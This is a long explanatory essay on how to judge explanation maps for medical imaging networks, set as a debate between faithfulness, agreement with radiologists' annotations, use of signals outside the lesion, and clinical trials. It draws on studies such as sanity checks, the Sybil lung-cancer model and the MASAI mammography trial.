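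Part of that result follows from the definition. Every method explained the same networks, with the same wrong predictions, so a method that highlights the tumour more often overall will usually highlight it more often when the prediction is wrong. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether the pattern would hold among highly faithful methods.

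Even a faithful map can mislead by making a wrong prediction convincing. If a network classifies a benign nodule as malignant because of its ragged edge, a faithful map will highlight the nodule, and a radiologist may find the map convincing. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore propose faithfulness and control over the number of misleading explanations as minimum requirements. Judging a map only by faithfulness is stricter than their position because it excludes the annotations or doctors' opinions needed to count misleading explanations.

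### Maps that survived the scrambling of the network

The best-known evidence for the faithfulness side is an experiment showing that some popular maps barely depended on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until they had erased everything the network had learned. At each stage they made new maps and compared them with the originals. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially.

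Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

The signed scores from integrated gradients lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues explain that methods of this type roughly multiply the gradient by the input, so the structure of the input can dominate the map. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ can leave dark lung blank on a CT scan, and it would also make a bright nodule stand out even if the gradients were noise.

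In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images the network did no better than guessing, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's output. As they point out, if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

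They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Some looked strikingly similar. This matters for agreement scores because lesions often have edges. An edge detector run on a chest scan would trace the rim of a nodule, along with the ribs and blood vessels, and a radiologist might take the bright rim as evidence that the network had found the nodule.

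Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that only two of the methods fully passed, and that some numerical measures detected a change between maps that looked much the same to the eye. Researchers now routinely use the weight test to check new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of network and reports that the maps change considerably.

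Grad-CAM passed, so the experiment doesn't discredit every map in current use. But passing doesn't establish that a map is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong regions of the original scan. Checking whether it highlights the right ones is harder, because measures of faithfulness have their own problems.

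### A map shows where, but not what

Even a faithful map shows only a location. A nodule's size, density, texture and edge are all in roughly the same place, so a radiologist who sees the nodule highlighted still doesn't know which of these properties raised the predicted risk, or whether the network responded to something irrelevant in the same pixels, such as scanner noise.

The neurosurgeons in the brain-tumour study ran into this problem. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh quote one who compared the map to asking which part of a car makes it move and being shown a dashboard with red on the accelerator and several other buttons. He wondered whether a red area meant central necrosis, the dead tissue inside a tumour that helps doctors grade it, but the map had not highlighted necrosis elsewhere in the scan. He concluded, "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything." Another doctor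 said it was clear which spots the map highlighted but not why they were important.

Judging maps by whether they match radiologists' annotations can hide the fact that a pneumothorax network is detecting chest drains, although supporters of matching expect a map to expose this shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in their data contained a drain, and that the network performed far worse on cases without one.

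*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later linked drains to a gap in model performance between male and female patients. The gap was statistically significant when drains occurred at their natural rates, but not when the researchers balanced the data by whether a drain was present. They concluded that the shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

A doctor inserts a chest drain into the space where air has collected, so the tube can lie inside or just beside the area that a radiologist marks as pneumothorax. The map for a network that detects only the tube could therefore match the annotation. Grad-CAM would be particularly unlikely to separate the tube from the pneumothorax, because each cell in a 14-by-14 map of an X-ray 40 cm wide covers nearly 3 cm, while a drain is usually about a centimetre wide or less.

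The example weakens the case for agreement, but it also shows a limit of faithfulness. A coarse map could accurately show that the network used that part of the chest without showing the doctor whether it used the drain or the air. A more direct test is to edit the drain out of the image, leave the air in place and see whether the prediction changes. A written description, as in the bee example, might help the doctor, but someone would have to check that it was faithful too.

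### Whether a doctor can use a faithful map

A faithful map is of little help to a doctor who can't make sense of it. Suppose a network estimates cancer risk from a faint texture spread through both lungs. A faithful map would be a haze over most of the scan, which a radiologist could neither check nor act on. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Dembinsky and colleagues also require plausibility, because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers it desirable alongside faithfulness. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may benefit more from explanations that fit their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm,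 and reports that users never asked to understand how the algorithm works.

This is a good objection to showing doctors a map just because it is faithful. It is a weaker argument for scoring maps against annotations, because a map can be intelligible without overlapping a lesion. A map that highlights an ECG electrode has an IoU of 0, yet any radiologist can understand it and see that something is wrong.

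For the network that uses lung texture, supporters of faithfulness could recommend telling the doctor that no readable explanation is available, and keeping the map for engineers who test the network before a hospital installs it. That would be better than showing the doctor a tidy map highlighting a nodule the network ignored. But supporters who recommend this concede that faithfulness alone doesn't make a map worth showing to a doctor.

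Once researchers have established that a map is faithful, comparing it with the annotation shows whether the network used the lesion. The agreement score can then be used to evaluate the network on a large scale. *Explanation Alignment* notes that inspecting maps one by one is tedious and can lead to cherry-picking, and that researchers designed agreement scores to avoid this. A hospital with 10,000 scans could sort them by IoU and examine the lowest-scoring ones first, where reliance on electrodes or markers would tend to show up.

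Those who judge the map itself only by faithfulness can still use agreement in this way. But they would test faithfulness first, reversing the order in Lago and colleagues' framework.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh make a related concession. They reject agreement as a goal but accept it as an intermediate step in measuring whether maps are useful for a specific purpose. If the purpose is to help doctors recognise wrong predictions, researchers can calculate

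$$U = \mathrm{corr}(P, G)$$

where $P$ is the agreement score for each scan and $G$ measures how good the prediction was. A method does well if its maps match the annotation when the network is right and miss it when the network is wrong. A method that always highlights the lesion gets no credit, because its agreement score carries no information about the prediction. For detecting bias, $G$ would instead record whether the network had used a known irrelevant feature.

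The results they cite are modest. In earlier work on grading brain tumours, the team found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between agreement and prediction quality for 16 methods. Sun and colleagues studied networks that identified enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and found that only two of six methods were highly sensitive to an irrelevant feature.

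## The case that a model may use signals radiologists do not mark

A faithful map shows what a network used, but not whether the network was right to use it. A third position is that networks may legitimately use parts of a scan that radiologists leave unmarked. Its supporters agree that a map highlighting healthy-looking lung could reveal a fault, but say it does not necessarily do so, because the lung outside a nodule can also contain information about cancer.

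### Three kinds of off-lesion signal

An off-lesion signal is information outside the annotated region that changes the network's output. Whether a network should use it depends on where it comes from:

- Known findings are things that radiologists recognise but do not outline as the lesion, such as emphysema (damage to the air sacs, usually from smoking) or signs of age in the bones and arteries.
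- Unnamed biological signals are real properties of the patient's body that are related to the disease but that nobody has described.
- Artefacts come from the equipment, the hospital or the way researchers assembled the dataset.

This position requires only that two kinds of unmarked signal exist, known findings and biological signals that radiologists have not named. Its supporters can accept that networks also use artefacts, as Sybil did when ECG electrodes raised a patient's predicted risk. Known findings outside the outlined nodule are enough to reject a rule that every map must match the outline. The stronger claim that radiologists can learn something new from a network requires the unnamed signals.

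There is good evidence that known findings at one location can predict lung cancer at another. *CT-Detected Subsolid Nodules* followed patients scanned at two Dutch academic hospitals between 2004 and 2012, using scans that showed no lung cancer. Patients whose earliest scan showed more part-solid and ground-glass nodules (hazy spots that don't fully hide the lung behind them) had a higher risk of a later cancer at a different location. A network that used those nodules would be using sound evidence, but its map would not overlap with an annotation drawn where the cancer later appeared, giving an IoU of 0.

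The evidence linking emphysema to lung cancer is more mixed. *CT Scan Screening for Lung Cancer* reports that in an Italian screening trial, emphysema and nodules on the first scan were the strongest predictors of cancers found after that scan. But one study that measured emphysema by computer found no link with cancer, and a meta-analysis found a link only in studies that assessed emphysema by eye. The readers may have been responding to a pattern that the automated density measurement missed. If so, even emphysema, a familiar finding, may include a feature that nobody has properly described.

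Artefacts can affect the same model. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites research showing that Sybil's risk scores are sensitive to slice thickness and to the reconstruction kernel, a setting that makes the image sharper or smoother but doesn't affect the patient's risk of cancer.

### Why a future cancer may have no lesion to annotate

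Suppose a tumour doubles in volume every 150 days, and a scan reveals it at 15 mm across. At that rate, it would have measured about 8.5 mm a year before the scan, which a radiologist could see and outline. Six years before the scan, it would have measured about 0.5 mm, too small to show up on a scan with 1 mm slices, or it might not have existed yet.

A model that predicts lung cancer several years ahead has to use something other than a visible tumour for some patients, or it will fail to predict their cancers. Any warning in those patients' early scans might be spread through both lungs. If a radiologist marked an early scan after the diagnosis, the mark would record the site of the cancer, not any evidence visible when the scan was taken.

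Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023), in *Sybil*, set out to build a model of this kind that needs only a low-dose scan, not the patient's age, smoking history or other clinical information. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) and Sobieski and colleagues describe the design, which works in four steps:

1. A three-dimensional convolutional network turns the whole scan into feature maps.
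2. A max-pooling branch keeps the strongest responses in the feature maps.
3. A separate attention branch gives more weight to the slices and regions that are most relevant to the risk.
4. A final layer combines the two branches into a base risk, then adds an amount for each further year. The amount can't be negative, so the cumulative risk never falls.

The developers trained Sybil five times and average the five predictions. For the man with the 1.5 cm nodule in Yee's report, the predicted risk was 13.1% within one year, 20.2% within two and 31.2% within six. Sobieski and colleagues found that the base risk correlates almost perfectly with the cumulative risks, so all the scores rank patients in nearly the same order. This suggests that Sybil doesn't use very different evidence for tumours already present and cancers years away.

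### Training Sybil with radiologists' annotations

Sybil's developers trained it on over 28,000 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a US trial that enrolled only current and former smokers. They used annotations during training, but the trained model runs without them. *NLST-Sybil* (2025), the published set of these annotations, reports that two thoracic radiologists worked together to draw boxes round suspicious lesions on successive slices of scans from participants who developed cancer within a year.

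The radiologists who annotated scans for Sybil had trial records that gave the slice numbers of cancerous nodules and the sites of cancers confirmed by biopsy. They also drew boxes around lesions at the sites of later cancers, even when a lesion had no features specific to cancer. A radiologist without the records might not have marked every one of these lesions, so some of Sybil's annotations already go beyond what radiologists would mark in ordinary practice.

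The training loss had three parts. One compared the predicted risk for each year with whether the person had been diagnosed by then. The other two penalised the attention branch when its weights didn't match the cancerous lung or the radiologists' boxes.

That description mentions no similar constraint on the max-pooling branch. This branch can pass on a strong response from anywhere in the chest, including outside the lesion, and the final layer uses it alongside the attention branch. An attention map that matches the radiologists' boxes may therefore leave out part of what determined the score. Sybil is a mixed case in this dispute because its developers trained only one of the two branches to match annotations.

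### What validation shows about cancers nobody can see yet

Researchers have tested Sybil in more places than most models of its kind. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review that found 91 new risk models for lung screening and nodules, few of them externally validated. Sybil's developers tested it on held-out NLST scans and on scans from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk* gives the longer-term results from those tests.

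Three more validations of the model followed in 2025. Lee and colleagues tested it on people at a check-up facility. Yeon Wook Kim's team in South Korea tested it on people who had arranged their own screening (Diagnostic Imaging, *Can AI Predict Future Lung Cancer Risk from a Single CT Scan?*). The third test was at UI Health, a hospital system in Chicago (ecancer, 2025), where 62% of participants identified as non-Hispanic Black (ILCN).

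| Where the scans came from | Size | AUC for one year | AUC for six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held out of training | 6,282 scans | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 8,821 scans | 0.86 | not available |
| Chang Gung Memorial Hospital | 12,280 scans | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Check-up facility (Lee and colleagues) | 18,057 people | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Self-arranged screening, South Korea | over 21,000 people | 0.86 | 0.74 |
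| UI Health, Chicago | 2,092 scans | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The one-year results are strong and fairly consistent, but most cancers diagnosed within a year are probably visible on the scan, so the results could come largely from recognising suspicious nodules. The six-year results don't isolate invisible cancers either, because they include people whose tumours were already visible. ILCN reports that the Chicago results remained strong after the researchers excluded cancers diagnosed within three months. That exclusion removes the most obvious tumours, but not a small visible nodule that doctors watched for six months before taking a biopsy.

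Another 2025 test suggests that Sybil's performance depends heavily on nodules. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* compared Sybil with the Brock model in patients who all had a nodule that had not gone away, so the presence of a nodule couldn't help to rank them. Sybil's one-year AUC fell to 0.666. Many of the scans used contrast dye, unlike Sybil's training scans, but the AUC was still only 0.678 among the 121 patients scanned without it. The patients came from hospitals rather than screening programs, which may also have lowered the result.

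Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on invisible cancers, because they separated tumours that were visible on the first scan from those that were not. Among heavy smokers, the AUC was 0.94 for visible cancers and 0.70 for those not yet visible. Among people who had never smoked or had smoked lightly, it was 0.89 for visible cancers and 0.56 for those not yet visible, which is barely better than chance. These figures are imprecise because the two groups had only 24 and 41 cancers in total.

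An AUC of 0.70 would mean that Sybil can detect a signal of future cancer in scans without a visible tumour, but it wouldn't show what that signal is. Smoking damage is an obvious candidate. Heavy smokers differ in how much damage they have, while people who never smoked mostly have little, so a model that relied on it would do better among heavy smokers, as Sybil did. If Sybil does rely on smoking damage, the signal is a known finding.

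Lee and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, suggest a different explanation. Cancers in people who have smoked little or not at all more often begin as subsolid nodules and differ biologically, so Sybil may not have learned their early signs from a trial of smokers. *Radiomics for Dynamic Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in USPSTF-Ineligible Patients* also found that deep-learning methods designed for heavy smokers were less accurate in non-smokers and light smokers. Neither result distinguishes between the two explanations.

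Sybil's developers noticed early on that, on scans where they saw no cancer, the model had "some predictive power as to which lung would eventually develop cancer", as one of them, Jeremy Wohlwend, told MIT News in *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer*. He gave no figures, and choosing a lung at random would be right about half the time. Picking the correct lung is also much easier than finding the cancer's location, which Sybil's attention maps did poorly in Lee and colleagues' study.

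These results support using Sybil to rank patients more than they show that it has discovered a new sign of cancer. The American Thoracic Society, describing Kim's study, says that the model still needs prospective validation, meaning tests on patients followed from the time of the prediction. MIT Jameel Clinic, where researchers developed Sybil, says that 22 hospitals have installed it, while CHEST Physician describes it as a research tool with two prospective trials planned.

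### Information that experts had not read from images

Knee X-rays provide better evidence that images can contain overlooked medical information. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and one explanation was that the additional pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested whether the X-rays could explain the difference better.

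Pierson and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study, to train and test a network that predicts patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Adjusting for the network's prediction accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% when adjusting for the radiologists' grade. They concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from features of the knee that the standard grade doesn't capture.

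The network could use features that the grading scale leaves out because it was trained on patients' own reports. If it had been trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to ignore those features. Sybil is trained on later diagnoses, so it may also pick up signs that radiologists don't mark.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, later trained networks on knee X-rays from the same dataset, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These habits are not plausibly visible in the knee itself, and the researchers traced the predictions to confounding variables that the networks could detect in the images. Predicting an outcome from these X-rays is therefore not enough to show that its cause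 is in the knee. This doesn't refute Pierson and colleagues, however, because arthritis in the knee plausibly causes pain.

Networks can also recognise a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on X-rays, CT scans and mammograms labelled with patients' race. In external validation, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

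The researchers then looked for a simple explanation of how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density reached 0.61, as did the pattern of diseases. The researchers also filtered out the coarse structure or the fine detail of X-rays, and the networks could still recognise race from some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to a person. No single part of the body accounted for the result.

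Some of this signal may be an artefact. Lotter (2024) found that technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influenced networks' predictions of race (*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*). So a network can find a signal that remains predictive at new hospitals, while researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from the patient's body.

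He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From Signal to Knowledge*, asked whether a CT scanner records diagnostic information that the finished image loses. The scanner measures how much X-ray energy gets through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs these measurements into the slices that radiologists read. The raw data take up 10 to 20 times as much storage as the images.

The study included 276 patients at one Chinese hospital, each with a lung lesion larger than 2 cm and a diagnosis from pathology. The researchers trained networks on the raw data to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, then combined the networks' outputs with those of four standard CT models. On the 55 test patients, the raw data alone gave an AUC of 0.782. Adding the best of three raw-data networks to each CT model raised its AUC by 0.022 to 0.046.

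He and colleagues concluded that raw data contain diagnostic information that the images lack. That is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the raw data alone ran from 0.592 to 0.924, and since 82% of all patients had cancer, the test set probably contained only about ten benign cases. Combining two networks can also improve results even when both use the same images.

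If the study's result holds, the overlooked information is mostly in the lesion, so the study isn't evidence for signals outside it. The researchers used radiologists' outlines to choose which part of the raw data to feed to the network, and their Grad-CAM maps gave the lesion up to about twice as much weight per point as its surroundings.

### Making a signal visible to doctors

Researchers use counterfactual images to try to identify which property of the tissue a network responded to, because an attribution map does not show this. A generative model produces a slightly altered version of a scan that changes the network's prediction. A doctor can compare the two versions and try to describe the difference.

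Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a classifier to find out whether the images contain any signal for the task.
2. Train an image generator under the guidance of that classifier, so that it learns to reproduce the features that affect the prediction.
3. Find the features with the most influence, and generate versions of the same image with more or less of each one.
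4. Show the images to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who suggest what each feature might be and why it predicts the outcome.

They tested it on eight tasks using chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outside of the eye, and found all three kinds of signal. Some features were familiar, such as an enlarged heart or particular types of cataract. Others were artefacts, including underexposure in chest X-rays, which the classifier associated with abnormality, and eye make-up, which another classifier associated with low haemoglobin. They also found physiologically plausible but previously unknown features, such as differences between men's and women's retinas.

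The make-up example shows that the panel matters because the generator can make a feature visible but can't establish whether it has anything to do with the patient's blood. Lang and colleagues present the experts' explanations as hypotheses for further research. A generated pair may also mislead if the generator changes two things at once, since a doctor may describe the more noticeable change while the network responds to the other.

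Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested whether doctors could learn to see such a signal. They trained a neural network to recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. They used visualisations of what influenced the model, not counterfactual images, to identify 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine were significant in a second set of images, and five of those held up in a third. For example, male eyes had a longer and more branched network of blood vessels and a darker area round the optic nerve.

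The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better. This is the clearest support for the more ambitious claim, because the network's signal became a set of measurable features that people could use without the network. Sex is easy to confirm, though, because researchers know it for every patient without the photograph. A sign of future lung cancer would be harder to confirm, since researchers might have to wait six years to learn whether each prediction was right.

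### When a predictive signal is not medically valid

The main objection to this position is that a signal can predict the label without being a sound basis for a diagnosis. Race is the clearest case. Suppose a hospital follows up abnormal scans less often in Black patients, so some of their cancers never enter its records. A network that can recognise race may learn to give Black patients lower risk scores. Its AUC on that hospital's records would improve, and it might also do well at other hospitals with the same pattern of care, but it would harm the patients whom doctors had already overlooked.

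This could happen in lung screening. Gichoya and colleagues included NLST scans in their study, and Sybil's developers trained it on scans from the same trial. Information about race was therefore probably available to Sybil during training, though this doesn't show that Sybil uses it. A supporter of annotations could argue that "unrecognised signal" is too generous a term when a network relies on healthy-looking tissue, because the network could just as easily be detecting the patient's race or the hospital's scanner.

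People who would allow signals from outside the lesion can reply that requiring maps to match annotations doesn't solve this problem. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict race from images of every body region the researchers examined. A network might therefore detect race from the tissue inside the radiologist's outline, much as a pneumonia network could identify the hospital from the lungs.

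They can also point out that expert standards miss some relevant information. In the knee study, the radiologists' grade accounted for little of the racial gap in pain, and requiring networks to agree with that grade would have preserved the omission. Doctors use severity grades to help decide who gets a knee replacement, so leaving information out can harm patients too.

These are good reasons not to reject a network just because its map falls outside the lesion, but they don't justify trusting it. Recognition of race held up in external validation, so passing that test can't be enough to show that a signal is medically valid. Anyone who wants to use an unnamed signal in a clinic should have to show that it still predicts the disease among patients who are alike in race, hospital, scanner and known findings. For Sybil, that would mean comparing people with similar smoking histories and similar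 emphysema, none of whom has a visible tumour. If its scores still separated those who later developed cancer from those who did not, known findings could not fully explain its predictions.

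## The case for requiring clinical evidence instead of maps

Some researchers think that evidence from patients should decide whether hospitals use a network. They would not require its maps to agree with annotations or to be faithful to the network. They think developers should test the network together with the doctors who use it, and show that patients do at least as well as they would without it. Comparing patients who are alike except for their scores from the network would show whether it adds anything to known findings.

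Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. It holds that doctors are justified in using a system's output once the system has passed the established safety and reliability tests for medical drugs and devices. On the opposing Explanation View, doctors also need to understand why the system produced that output for that patient.

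Suppose a hospital can choose between two lung-cancer networks with the same false-alarm rate. One finds 70 of every 100 cancers and displays maps that match the radiologists' annotations, while the other finds 80 and displays no map. If the hospital insists on a map, it will miss ten more cancers in every hundred. Supporters of the Validation View would ask what benefit the map gives patients to make up for those missed cancers.

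### Why some critics of maps prefer clinical testing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known version of the argument in 2021, in an article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. Holm sets out two objections that critics raise against maps. One is the interpretability gap. A map shows which part of an image influenced the network but not what in that part mattered, so the doctor has to work out the rest. People tend to confirm what they already believe, so a doctor who considers a nodule's ragged edge suspicious will probably assume that the network responded to the edge too. A doctor who makes such an assumption without noticing is at greater risk of error than the neurosurgeon who compared his map to a dashboard, because he noticed that something was missing.

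The other objection is that these methods construct a rationale after the network has produced its output, so the rationale may not reflect how the network reached that output. The experiment in which maps persisted after the network was scrambled supports this objection for some methods, though not for Grad-CAM. University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* also reports that Ghassemi's research suggests doctors may over-trust AI tools that seem more transparent.

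Holm notes that critics of this kind still see a use for explanations while developers are building a system. But Ghassemi and her co-authors ask that using its output on patients be justified by "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible. Developers should show that health outcomes improve and that the system doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

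McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) take a more moderate position in *Believing in black boxes*, arguing that explanations are valuable only as a means to other things, such as better performance and trust. On this view, a hospital could show radiologists a map if tests found that it helped them read scans, but would have no reason to require a map that made no difference.

Defenders of maps also appeal to results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, increase the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. McCoy and colleagues could accept the accuracy claim wherever someone had demonstrated it. The justification claim is harder to settle with a trial, because a doctor might owe a patient reasons even if giving those reasons didn't change the outcome.

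### The comparison with drugs

Some supporters of requiring clinical evidence want medicine to hold machine learning to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. If trials are enough for a drug, these supporters see no reason to require explanations for a network as well. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument and associates it with London (2019) and with Durán and Jongsma (2021).

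The history of medicine also gives supporters a reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. A map centred on a nodule also offers a plausible explanation of why a prediction is right, and that explanation could be false too.

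Supporters add that doctors' judgements are often opaque too. A radiologist who finds a nodule worrying can usually give a reason, but it may be a rationalisation, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree. This weakens the case for holding networks to a standard that people don't meet. But a colleague can ask the radiologist to look again or to say what would change their mind, which isn't possible with a risk score.

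A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows what can go wrong when doctors don't know what a prediction depends on. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more readable model, in which they could correct the effect of asthma by hand.

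Supporters of clinical testing reply that the network correctly predicted what it had been trained to predict, which was who would die given the usual treatment. Its predictions would be wrong only as a guide to who needed admission, and nobody should use them that way without first testing them for that purpose. This is a good reply, but if doctors in a trial had used the score to decide whom to admit, the trial might have revealed the problem only after they had sent patients with asthma home.

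The hypothetical hospital's choice is also harder than it looked, because the 70 and 80 cancers are what each network finds by itself, while patients' outcomes depend on what radiologists do with those findings. Radiologists who could check the first network's output might correct enough of its errors to outperform radiologists using the second. Supporters of clinical testing can accept this, since they would test radiologists with each network and choose the network that led to better results.

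### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden is a good example of the evidence they want. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' work without missing more cancers.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. Women who came for screening at four sites were randomly allocated, unless they opted out, to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara analysed the images first:

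1. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10 they read the images first without marks, then with marks that the program had placed on suspicious regions.
4. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
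5. Radiologists made the final decision in every case.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

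| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is just under the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading passed, but the trial didn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

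ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, emphasises 27% fewer aggressive cancers on its page *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*. That figure matches the 43 interval cancers of the relevant types in the AI group and 59 in the control group, a comparison that Gommers and colleagues present only as descriptive.

In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that the AI group required 44.3% fewer readings than the control group (46,345 compared with 83,231). Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. Some of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue (60 compared with 38). Low-grade cancers of this kind might never harm the patient, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit.

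### What MASAI shows about the program's reasoning

The trial's outcomes did not measure whether the program's scores depended on the regions it marked. A score of 10 could have come from a small cluster of calcium deposits, the texture of the whole breast or some property of the machine, and the trial would have counted the result the same way. Supporters of clinical testing consider this a strength, because the researchers could assess the procedure's safety without determining what the scores were based on.

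But the system that MASAI tested, Transpara, gave radiologists marks on the mammogram as well as a score. Its developers trained and tested it with a database that included annotations of more than 10,000 cancers, based on biopsy results. Some annotations marked places on earlier mammograms where a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. Transpara's marks are a detector's output, not an attribution map of the overall score, but they do show the radiologist where to look.

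The radiologists also overruled the program often. It flagged 490 women's examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. The trial doesn't show how much the marks contributed to those decisions, because the two groups also differed in how many radiologists read each scan and in whether they saw a risk score. MASAI therefore can't support the claim that radiologists would do just as well without the marks. Testing that claim would take a trial in which both groups had the same scores and only one had the marks.

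An earlier generation of detection software provides better support for putting results first. Those programs also marked suspicious regions on mammograms, so radiologists could check what the software had found. According to Lång and colleagues, the programs increased false positives and costs, and their use in screening could not be justified. In one study, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, which wasn't statistically significant, and detection of invasive cancers didn't rise in parallel. A hospital would have needed to know what happened to patients to distinguish those programs from Transpara, since both drew marks on the image.

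### Patients and scanners outside the trial

A trial covers only certain patients, machines and doctors. In MASAI, 16 radiologists at a single centre, most of them experienced, used one version of the software to read images from one make of mammography machine. The researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so the results can't show whether the software worked equally well across racial groups. ScreenPoint Medical itself points out that practice in the United States differs, with a single reader, annual screening and a newer type of mammogram that records the breast in layers.

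Drug trials have similar limits, but a network has an additional weakness because its input depends on the equipment, whereas a tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained at two hospitals did clearly worse in Indiana. Developers also update software, so a hospital may run a version that nobody tested in the trial.

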